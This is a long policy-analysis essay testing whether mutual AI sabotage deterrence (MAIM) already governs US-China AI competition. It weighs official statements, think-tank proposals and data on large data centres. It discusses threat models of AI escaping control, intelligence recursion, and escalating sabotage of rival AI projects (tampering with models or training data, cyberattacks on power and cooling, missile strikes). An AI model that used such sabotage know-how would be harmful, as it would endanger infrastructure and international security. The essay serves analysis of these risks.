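# Does deterrence by mutual sabotage already describe US-China competition over advanced AI?

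## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete over advanced AI. According to the theory, if one state bids for dominance by seeking an AI lead large enough to impose its will on the others, its rivals will sabotage the project, and states that expect this will refrain from bidding. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the term in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper on what superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would mean for national security.

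Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Their paper combines deterrence with two more conventional policies: keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and staying competitive in chips and military technology. Most of the paper is advice to governments, but the abstract also asserts as fact that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In practice, that means the United States and China, with Russia sometimes in a minor role.

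### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the form of nuclear deterrence in which each side can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Since a first strike would be suicidal, neither side launches one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven facts that support this arrangement. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event, so both sides know where the red line is. The victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them. Enough of its weapons survive for it to retaliate, and the attacker cannot stop them from arriving. Warheads do not launch themselves. Each side also knows all of this about the other.

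Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), then apply the same list to AI. They find no clear red line, poor visibility, poor attribution and no shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure or worried about the remaining items, which are whether the means to retaliate would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether anyone could lose control of the technology.

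Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong standard. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at Hendrycks's center.) MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals disable a project to prevent what it would let its owner do later, even if nobody has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On this view, a saboteur does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody could prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks had already played down the analogy with MAD in a podcast interview in the month of publication, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He said that he used the acronym largely as an allusion, and that the broader phenomenon is shared vulnerability,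 which also exists for power grids and financial systems.

The reply answers the points about retaliation but is much weaker on visibility and shared understanding. Prevention requires good visibility because the saboteur has to find the project and judge how far along it is, and fear of sabotage won't restrain a state that doesn't expect it. Even attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They want early, mild attacks to warn a state that it has gone too far, but the state has to recognize that someone sent the warning, and its engineers might blame a failed training run on a software fault.

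### The argument step by step

The first step in the argument is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents this as a dilemma. If the builder keeps control, it can use the system against everyone else. Hendrycks's examples in the Frazier interview are AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that nuclear submarines can't hide, and AI that designs a missile defence good enough to block an adversary's retaliation. If the builder loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder's allies. The builder's intentions hardly matter. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

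In this argument, rivals fear a large gap in capabilities between states, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one will open. When they wrote, they put China about six months behind and thought it could very likely steal the weights of an American model (the numbers that make up a trained AI) if it wanted to. Proponents of MAIM reply that a large gap could come from an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation autonomously, rather than assisting human researchers as they do today. Hendrycks illustrated this to Frazier with OpenAI, which he guessed had about 200 researchers. If 100,000 copies of an AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed replaced them, the company would have, on paper, 50,000 times the research labour. Shortages of computing power would reduce that figure, probably severely. But if even a small part of the increase remained, a lead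 of a few months could become impossible to close.

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore uses the recursion as its main example of a red line, a limit whose crossing would bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Critics think it could happen faster.

The second step is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres worth billions of dollars are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They expect these weaknesses to last for a while, because fixing them would take years and slow a company down relative to its competitors.

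Because rivals have both the motive and the means, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states seeking a monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." They use "maiming attack" for any action meant to disable or set back a rival's AI project. A state that expects such an attack has little reason to start the project.

Maiming attacks come in degrees, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them on an example escalation ladder:

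- Espionage damages nothing, but it tells a state what there is to hit.
- Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders or hackers tamper with a model, its training data or a chip factory, so that the project disappoints and its owners may not know why.
- Overt cyberattacks go after things like a data centre's cooling or the power plant that feeds it, and the victim will notice.
- Kinetic attacks destroy the buildings and machines physically, for example with missiles.
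- Broader hostilities, at the top, threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks told Frazier that kinetic strikes would be "pretty needless", since knocking out the nearby power plant should be enough. Escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether a milder action will work.

### Denial, punishment and the size of the prize

The ladder mixes two kinds of deterrence, as David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.) Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as sabotaging an AI project does. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded, as the top rung does by extending the threat to other assets.

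The difference matters because of how much is at stake. Suppose a state values dominance at *V*, its project costs *c*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. If successful sabotage costs the state only the project, then bidding pays on average whenever

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

If dominance is worth a hundred times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 times in 100 before the bid stops being worthwhile. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that gives up its AI programme is about as badly off as one whose programme is wrecked by a rival, so the threat of wrecking it is a weak reason to give it up. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. He concludes that MAIM would have to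 rely on punishment, which is more dangerous for everyone.

There are good answers to this argument. The formula treats sabotage as a single event, while a rival could strike again after every repair. Abecassis concedes that leaders are often risk-averse and turn down gambles that look good on average. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal what it was doing. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, if it steers states away from the riskiest methods or makes those methods slower and more expensive. That weaker standard is reasonable for a policy, but it makes the descriptive claim harder to test, since a small change in one state's approach could then pass for deterrence.

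### "Already describes", "already approaching", "could emerge"

The paper is inconsistent about how much of this has happened. In the paper's abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the situation, because sabotage is relatively easy. In the summary the superpowers are "already approaching" it, in the introduction it "could emerge", and in the answers to frequently asked questions at the end the dynamic "may soon exist". Under one of the figures, they write that it holds "once MAIM is common knowledge". That is a demanding condition, because each side must know the logic, know that the other side knows it, and so on. The idea could hardly have been common knowledge when the paper introducing it was published.

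Hendrycks made the weaker claim when he spoke to Frazier in March 2025. "I'm describing where the world might be at later," he said. He was not claiming that China was discussing such things at the time, and he doubted it was considering the idea. He expected decision makers to accept the idea as AI became more prominent.

By September the account of how MAIM relates to the present had changed again. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as a "regime of unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack each other's projects, and they present MAIM as a more stable arrangement that states could turn this into through escalation ladders, talks and inspections. (Strategists usually keep "preemption" for an attack that forestalls an imminent one. "Preventive", the word in the original abstract, better describes sabotaging a project that may be a year from harming anyone.) On this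 account MAIM is something states might build out of the default, so inaction alone cannot have put it in place.

Wildeford and Delaney complained early on that Hendrycks and colleagues had blurred whether MAIM was a claim about how the world will work or how it should work. They assessed the descriptive version, thought it probably false, and noted that nations "do not yet operate under clear MAIM principles". A defender of the paper replied in the comments below their essay, granting that the paper could have been clearer and splitting the claim in two. The descriptive part is that states have the military ability to watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and that they have an incentive to do so if a large gap opens up or the project looks likely to escape control. The normative part is that states should preserve this vulnerability as the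 technology changes, for instance by not burying their data centres. The paper's own list of questions and answers fits this split, because it also bases the dynamic on capabilities and incentives that states already have.

This answer is clear, but it weakens the claim considerably, because capability and a conditional incentive don't mean that states hold back. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney takes descriptive MAIM to mean that the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own because of Chinese threats or attacks. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets there alone, a 60% chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and, given both, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a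 world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the premises surely influence each other, as Delaney notes for some of them. Still, Delaney is not hostile to the theory, and someone who gives the outcome a one in four chance does not think it has already arrived.

### Three readings of "already"

Much of the disagreement comes from people testing different claims. At least three are in circulation, and they get stronger as they go.

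On the *vulnerability reading*, each side can already disable or badly set back the other's leading AI projects. The comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay makes this claim, along with another about incentives. The vulnerability reading could be true even if no official in either government had thought about it.

The *signalling reading* adds that both governments know their AI projects are exposed to sabotage, that each believes the other might attempt it, and that each has in some way let the other know that it would.

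On the *behaviour reading*, each state holds back from something in AI that it would otherwise have attempted, because it expects sabotage.

Only the behaviour reading fits the definition in the abstract, which calls MAIM "a deterrence regime". Most neighbours could burn down each other's houses, but nobody would say that this is what keeps either of them from building an extension. If defenders meant only vulnerability by "already", it would have been accurate to say that the ingredients of MAIM exist, and the comparison with MAD, which governed how two superpowers behaved for decades, was premature.

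### What evidence would count

A checklist from Abecassis, based on the deterrence literature and especially on the work of Michael Mazarr at RAND, helps to show what separates the readings. For one state to deter another, seven things have to be true:

1. The other state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
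4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. So is its will to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other state stands to gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds MAIM weak on most of these, and weakest on the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja dispute how precise such a line has to be. One of Abecassis's points is hard to answer, though. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state has to be able to see a rival's progress before it can credibly threaten to punish it, and the inspections were supposed to provide that visibility.

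The vulnerability reading requires only parts of conditions 2 and 4, namely that each state can find the other's projects and damage them. Condition 4 also requires the capability to be credible, meaning that the other side believes in it, because a secret capability deters nobody. The signalling reading requires that belief, along with conditions 3 and 5. The behaviour reading requires all seven conditions to hold in both directions, since each country is supposed to be deterring the other. Private companies do most of the building, so a government that felt deterred would also have to restrain its own firms.

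| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Break-ins at leading AI developers; sabotage that cost a project months; a few large, known sites that would be hard to replace | Attacks that failed or caused only short delays; work that moved to hidden, scattered or hardened sites; exposure on one side only |
| Signalling | Doctrine or warnings, public or private, that name a rival's AI projects as targets; attacks that the attacker wanted the victim to notice | Officials who treat the other country's AI as ordinary commercial or military competition; talks on AI in which sabotage never comes up |
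| Behaviour | A project that a government stopped, slowed or opened to inspection, with some record that fear of attack was the reason; slowing on both sides | Governments that urge their developers on towards a recursion; restraint with a sufficient cause elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips or worries about safety |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI developers, and that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, because this is their job "even in low-stakes situations". They are surely right. Finding foreign spies or dormant malware is therefore weak evidence for MAIM, because both governments would spy and prepare attacks even if they had no concerns about superintelligence.

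Actual sabotage would be stronger evidence, but not equally for all three readings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default" and describes two ways it could work. States might carry out attacks, escalating step by step, or the threat alone might lead them to police themselves. A successful attack would confirm vulnerability, and it would also count as a signal if the victim recognised it as sabotage. But if the victim repaired the damage and carried on at full speed, the attack would be evidence against the behaviour reading, because it would show that sabotage was taking place but deterrence had failed.

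*Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers the most usable test of behaviour. In a race, each country tries to speed up while slowing its adversary, whereas under mutual deterrence both should slow down. Measures that hinder only the other side, such as export controls on chips, therefore fit a race at least as well as they fit MAIM, however much damage they do.

To show that the danger is real, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If a recursion is the red line, these companies were openly planning to cross it, which would be surprising if deterrence were working. A defender can reply that plans are easy to make, and that the threat only deters when someone comes close to carrying them out. MAIM could then be in force but untested, much as MAD was in years without a crisis. That is partly fair, but there was evidence of MAD even in those years.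 The superpowers built submarines to keep some of their missiles safe, set up a hotline, and negotiated limits on missile defence. If MAIM were operating in the same way, similar preparations should appear somewhere in budgets, doctrine, the siting of data centres or diplomacy, well before anyone came near a recursion.

An absence of both bids for dominance and attacks to stop them is the hardest observation to interpret. We would see it if deterrence worked perfectly, but also if neither government took superintelligence seriously enough to act. Abecassis ended the April 2025 essay by asking why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. The lack of visible threats counts somewhat against the signalling reading, because a threat that nobody has made or noticed is a poor deterrent, but it has no bearing on the vulnerability reading.

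## Do Washington and Beijing treat a rival's advanced AI as a threat to their survival?

MAIM depends on leaders being willing to risk conflict with a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI. Few would take that risk over a commercial setback. Leaders would have to believe the rival's AI could soon leave their country defenceless, and that attacking offered a better chance of survival than trying to keep up.

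### When a state attacks to stop a rival getting stronger

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work out which beliefs would matter most. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Their framework, as Clark quotes it in *Import AI 430* (2025), has four variables:

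1. The shift in the balance of power that leaders expect.
2. How well the available kinds of preventive attack would work.
3. What those attacks would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway, either because war is coming or because the rival would make excessive demands once it was stronger.

A rough calculation shows how the variables interact. Suppose leaders see a probability *q* that the rival will gain a decisive lead and use it to crush them. An attack would remove a fraction *s* of that danger, but it has a probability *w* of starting a general nuclear war. If being crushed and fighting a nuclear war are about equally bad, the attack makes sense only when

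*s* × *q* > *w*.

Leaders who put the danger to their state's survival at 10%, and who think sabotage would halve it, should accept at most a 5% risk of nuclear war. A deniable cyberattack might stay within that limit, but a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory probably wouldn't, because the strike would also endanger the state's survival. Burdette and Demelash similarly argue that leaders might gamble on force if they expected to be at the mercy of a deadly enemy and thought they could avoid escalation to a general war.

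They find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. They still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, repeats this claim.

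That last finding fits poorly with MAIM, in which the trailing country attacks the leader to stop it from getting too far ahead. Burdette and Demelash are more worried about a leader that already has AGI and wants to keep others from getting it. At present that would make the United States the likelier attacker, and its sabotage of a Chinese project would protect an American bid for dominance, whereas sabotage under MAIM is meant to deter such bids.

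Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up the framework by asking whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they believe the technology will transform the world. Their beliefs could matter even if they were wrong. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet, and the attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Karl Mueller in effect replies that a government could still attack first if it fears that its rival is close to such a strike, however unrealistic the strike is.

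### Washington expects to win a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the boldest American proposal in November 2024, a few months before MAIM had a name. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In MAIM's terms this is a call for a bid for dominance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against such a project because it would provoke rivals. The commission plainly thought AGI deserved a wartime scale of effort. But its recommendations are not binding, and it wanted the United States to speed up its own AGI development, which fear of Chinese sabotage did not deter it from proposing.

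On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for an AI slowdown. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call. President Trump responded the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

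Trump's other remarks make it hard to read the slogan as the premise of MAIM, although it does treat AI as a contest with one winner. He told a conference the following day that the danger was "a hoax" and that robots would not be taking over the world, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump evidently cares about beating China, but he thinks he is doing so, and he dismisses the risk of someone losing control of the technology, which is one of the two dangers that are supposed to drive states to sabotage.

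Leading Republicans in Congress used similar language. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, which would threaten every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones. Both men concluded from the danger of falling behind that American companies should keep going, and neither proposed stopping a Chinese project.

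On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). American officials who talk about competing with China over "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean ordinary chatbots, and their use of the phrase is no evidence that they share the worries behind MAIM. The order came on the same day as voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, so Trump was at least willing to treat AI as risky in some respects.

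Washington's specialists on China describe a serious threat, but mostly a different one. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) surveys the systems of seven Chinese developers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with close ties to the government. He worries that these systems can help with cyberattacks, weapons, censorship and espionage, and that countries which adopt cheap Chinese models will come to depend on them. His red lines are the levels of capability at which a Chinese system endangers American security, whether or not an American system is better. He recommends testing the models more quickly, publishing the results, issuing security alerts and sharing information with allies, but he doesn't recommend sabotage.

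Remler also complains that the government has been slow to do even the modest things it promised. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions since 2024. The lack of sanctions suggests that Washington does not regard Chinese AI as a threat to national survival, although governments neglect many things they say are vital.

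Two months later, another CNAS author took a position much closer to MAIM. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, is the lead author of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on how a country that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's systems. He suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and lists missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. This sequence closely resembles the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

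The headlines made this sound more like a plan than it was. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He doubts that whoever built it would automatically dominate the world, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would justify aggressive measures. He presumably thinks agencies haven't started, although as a think tank analyst he could easily be unaware of classified work.

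### Beijing fears subversion and containment

The most revealing Chinese document is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, so it would probably take part in any covert campaign against American AI. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry between great powers.

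Chen lists six risks. Hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and turn people against the Party. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. On this risk, the excerpts in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) name two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Foreign spies can use AI to collect secrets. "Certain countries" use their lead in chips and algorithms to hold others back. AI strains the laws and institutions that govern society, and is changing how wars are fought. The list does not include a rival reaching superintelligence first.

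Chen does regard foreign AI as a threat to survival in one sense, because he fears it could end Communist Party rule. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* presents this as the main point of his essay and contrasts it with American warnings that AI may escape control or endanger humanity. It also reports the view of Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, that Chen was in effect drawing a red line before talks with the Americans. But the line Gao describes protects data sovereignty and political security, so building a superintelligence would not necessarily cross it, while a popular American chatbot and a propaganda campaign could.

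Chen's proposals fit the problems he describes. He wants firmer Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI, better warning of new risks, and more research on chips and basic software. These are ways to keep out foreign influence and catch up. He also asks for closer study of where AI development is heading. A future case for sabotage would need such study, but so would almost any sensible policy.

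Xi Jinping's warnings have been closer to those in the MAIM paper. According to CBS News, he warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. If he thought an American project was close to escaping control, he would have a reason to welcome a slowdown, or even to cause one.

Yet when American executives proposed a slowdown in September, Beijing turned them down. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI, and called for its open and inclusive development. Xi's warnings may still have been sincere. Chinese officials could believe in the risk and still suspect the proposal, because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting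 China's access to advanced chips and had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was denying China the computing power to work at the frontier. Lee thinks each country mainly wants to make sure that the other can't cut off its access to technology. States that fear being cut off usually respond by finding other suppliers.

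Chinese policy also puts much of its effort into applying AI. The government's "AI Plus" initiative, which the current five-year plan made a priority, aims to spread the technology through the economy and the state. CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Beijing still takes AI seriously, and the same plan puts it first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. But the emphasis on applying AI suggests that Beijing expects the rewards to come gradually, through factories and exports.

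Di Dongsheng, a Chinese international relations scholar, offers a version of this view in *China's AI Strategy*, a translated essay. He compares the American pursuit of the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, to a quest for divine enlightenment, and expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble. Meanwhile, he argues, China should win over developing countries with cheap, open models, much as Mao's forces took the countryside before the cities. Anyone who holds this view has no reason to sabotage an American superintelligence project, because it would be better to let the Americans waste their money.

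Chinese commentary has been hostile to American proposals for preventive attack. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a response to Stokes in the state-run Global Times, compares armed attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warns of a war between nuclear powers. It says China will not let the "fantasy" succeed, but does not say how, and does not suggest that China should hold American data centres at risk in return. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) complains that the proposal uses a hypothetical technology to justify attacking real infrastructure. MAIM needs both sides to accept such attacks as a likely response to a bid for dominance. Global Times rejects the idea outright, although a state secretly preparing such attacks would be unlikely to announce it there.

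The exchange did favour the theory in one way, because Chinese readers now know that a Washington analyst with government experience has discussed bombing their data centres over AGI. Global Times also told them that such ideas could become official policy. Chinese planners who had never considered the possibility would now have to. This falls well short of the common knowledge between governments that *Superintelligence Strategy* requires, but it is closer than anything Hendrycks could cite in March 2025.

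### Contingency plans and leaders' beliefs

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mazarr considered whether either country feared a sudden shift that would justify an attack, and wrote that neither "seems to be thinking this way". American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking agreed that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

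Hendrycks and Khoja answered this kind of objection in 2025 by pointing out that security services routinely spy and prepare attacks. This is a good reason not to infer from Trump's speeches that American and Chinese officers have no files on each other's data centres. Such files very likely exist, and they would let leaders act much sooner if they changed their minds.

But Mazarr was writing about what leaders and experts believe, and a contingency plan is little evidence of that. Armed forces routinely plan for wars that their governments don't expect to fight. Unlike preparing an attack, ordering one against a nuclear power means accepting the risk *w* in the calculation above, and only someone who thought the rival's AI was very dangerous would do so. Deterrence depends on the rival expecting that order. If American leaders think Chinese leaders regard AGI as a bubble, they have little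 reason to expect an attack, however good China's plans are.

September 2026 was a fair test of Mazarr's judgement, which held up well. A leading developer had just warned publicly that a dangerous threshold might be less than a year away, but neither government publicly treated the warning as a reason to consider stopping the other's most advanced projects. Trump called the warnings a conspiracy that pleased China, and Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

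His forecast is weaker. Mazarr expects leaders to stay calm because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, and he thinks they will probably notice this. Yet he grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a single, profound threshold could change everything. The two governments already distrust each other enough to satisfy much of Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable, but they don't believe that a fast, decisive and lasting shift is coming. Evidence of a real intelligence recursion could convince them, and their agencies would already have plans for responding.

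### A lead of three months

The present calm depends largely on the small gap between the two countries. In January 2026 Trump said that the United States led China in AI "by a lot". Experts interviewed for *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) said that the lead was a few months, though the American advantage in the number and quality of chips was much larger. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where the gap has more direct military relevance.

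These figures compare released models. Developers on both sides may have better ones they haven't released, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country can run, which is where the American advantage in chips matters most.

If the gap stays at a few months, China can copy American methods or steal a model's weights, and have something similar before the United States has turned its lead into new weapons. Delaney lists this easier alternative to sabotage as a reason for China not to attack, but adds that a chip shortage might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models. But the small gap also means that if the United States reached AGI first, its monopoly might last only months unless it acted to stop China from catching up. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the United States would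 be most tempted to attack during that period.

Defenders of MAIM point out that an intelligence recursion could widen that gap. If the leading country begins one and its research becomes ten times as fast, a rival three months behind will reach the same starting point only after the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Even if the rival then speeds up just as much, it will remain 30 months behind by that measure. If shortages of computing power limit the speed-up to a factor of two, the gap will be only six months, and the leader may have gained little that it can use.

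A three-month lead can therefore be harmless or decisive depending on a factor that nobody can measure in advance, and even a large technical lead would not disarm a nuclear power overnight. Delaney adds that China's response would depend on the speed of recursive self-improvement. If it is slow, no decisive lead may open up and China has no need to attack. If it is very fast, China may not understand what is happening until it is too late. Beijing would have both a reason to act and the time to do it only if the process took months to years. Delaney thinks this middle case is likely, but also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, persuading them would take up some of the time China had to act.

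## Could each side find and disable the other's leading AI projects?

Leaders who feared a rival's AI project would still have to find it and be able to set it back by more than a few weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues think both are fairly easy. The ability to find and disable projects is the MAIM requirement most likely to be met already, because it doesn't depend on what anyone in Washington or Beijing believes.

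### A few very large sites

Anyone can look up the locations of many of the biggest AI data centres in a database that Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and other records. At the end of November 2026, it covered 99 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest sites are all in the United States and account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts.

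The table compares those five with a Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Computing power is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
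| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

The largest sites have also been growing faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has doubled about every nine months. Developers want larger sites because they make it easier to train more capable models. If the next major advance requires one of these sites, a saboteur will know roughly where to find the project.

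Data centers get harder to bury as they grow, because nearly all the electricity their chips use turns into heat that has to be removed. If SpaceXAI had put Colossus 2 inside a mountain, it would still need surface equipment to bring in more than a gigawatt of power and remove as much heat, and satellites could see that equipment and missiles could hit it. The rock would protect the chips, but excavation would presumably lengthen construction. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and any delay would come in a contest where the two countries are only months apart.

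Lax security at AI companies gives a rival another way to get into their systems. The commenter who defended the paper below Wildeford and Delaney's essay called the theft of model weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That stretches the term, since the victim's project continues as before.

The supply chain may be the weakest point. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that AI chips are largely fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving the industry's supply chains to the United States will take years. It also warns that a national project built from existing components might contain hidden Chinese back doors. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware "for months or years if they desired."

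### Hundreds of targets

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubt that all this amounts to a usable threat. In February 2026, Mazarr restated their argument that neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Epoch's figures support them if the target is a country's whole AI industry. In September Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing, so destroying all of them would have left more than half of it intact. The top five sites in the table hold roughly an eighth of the world total, calculated as 28% of that 44%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* separately put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If the stock has since doubled about every nine months, the five sites hold about a seventh of it.

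Under MAIM, however, a saboteur only has to stop one project, which means far fewer targets. According to Epoch AI, by mid-2026 Anthropic was using six of the large sites Epoch tracked, some of them shared, and OpenAI was using at least five. Losing its biggest site would badly hurt either company but not put it out of business. A government that thought the project vital could also lend it other companies' chips, which would bring the number of targets back towards RAND's hundreds. The objection is therefore weak against a surprise attack on one company but strong against a campaign to stop a country determined to continue.

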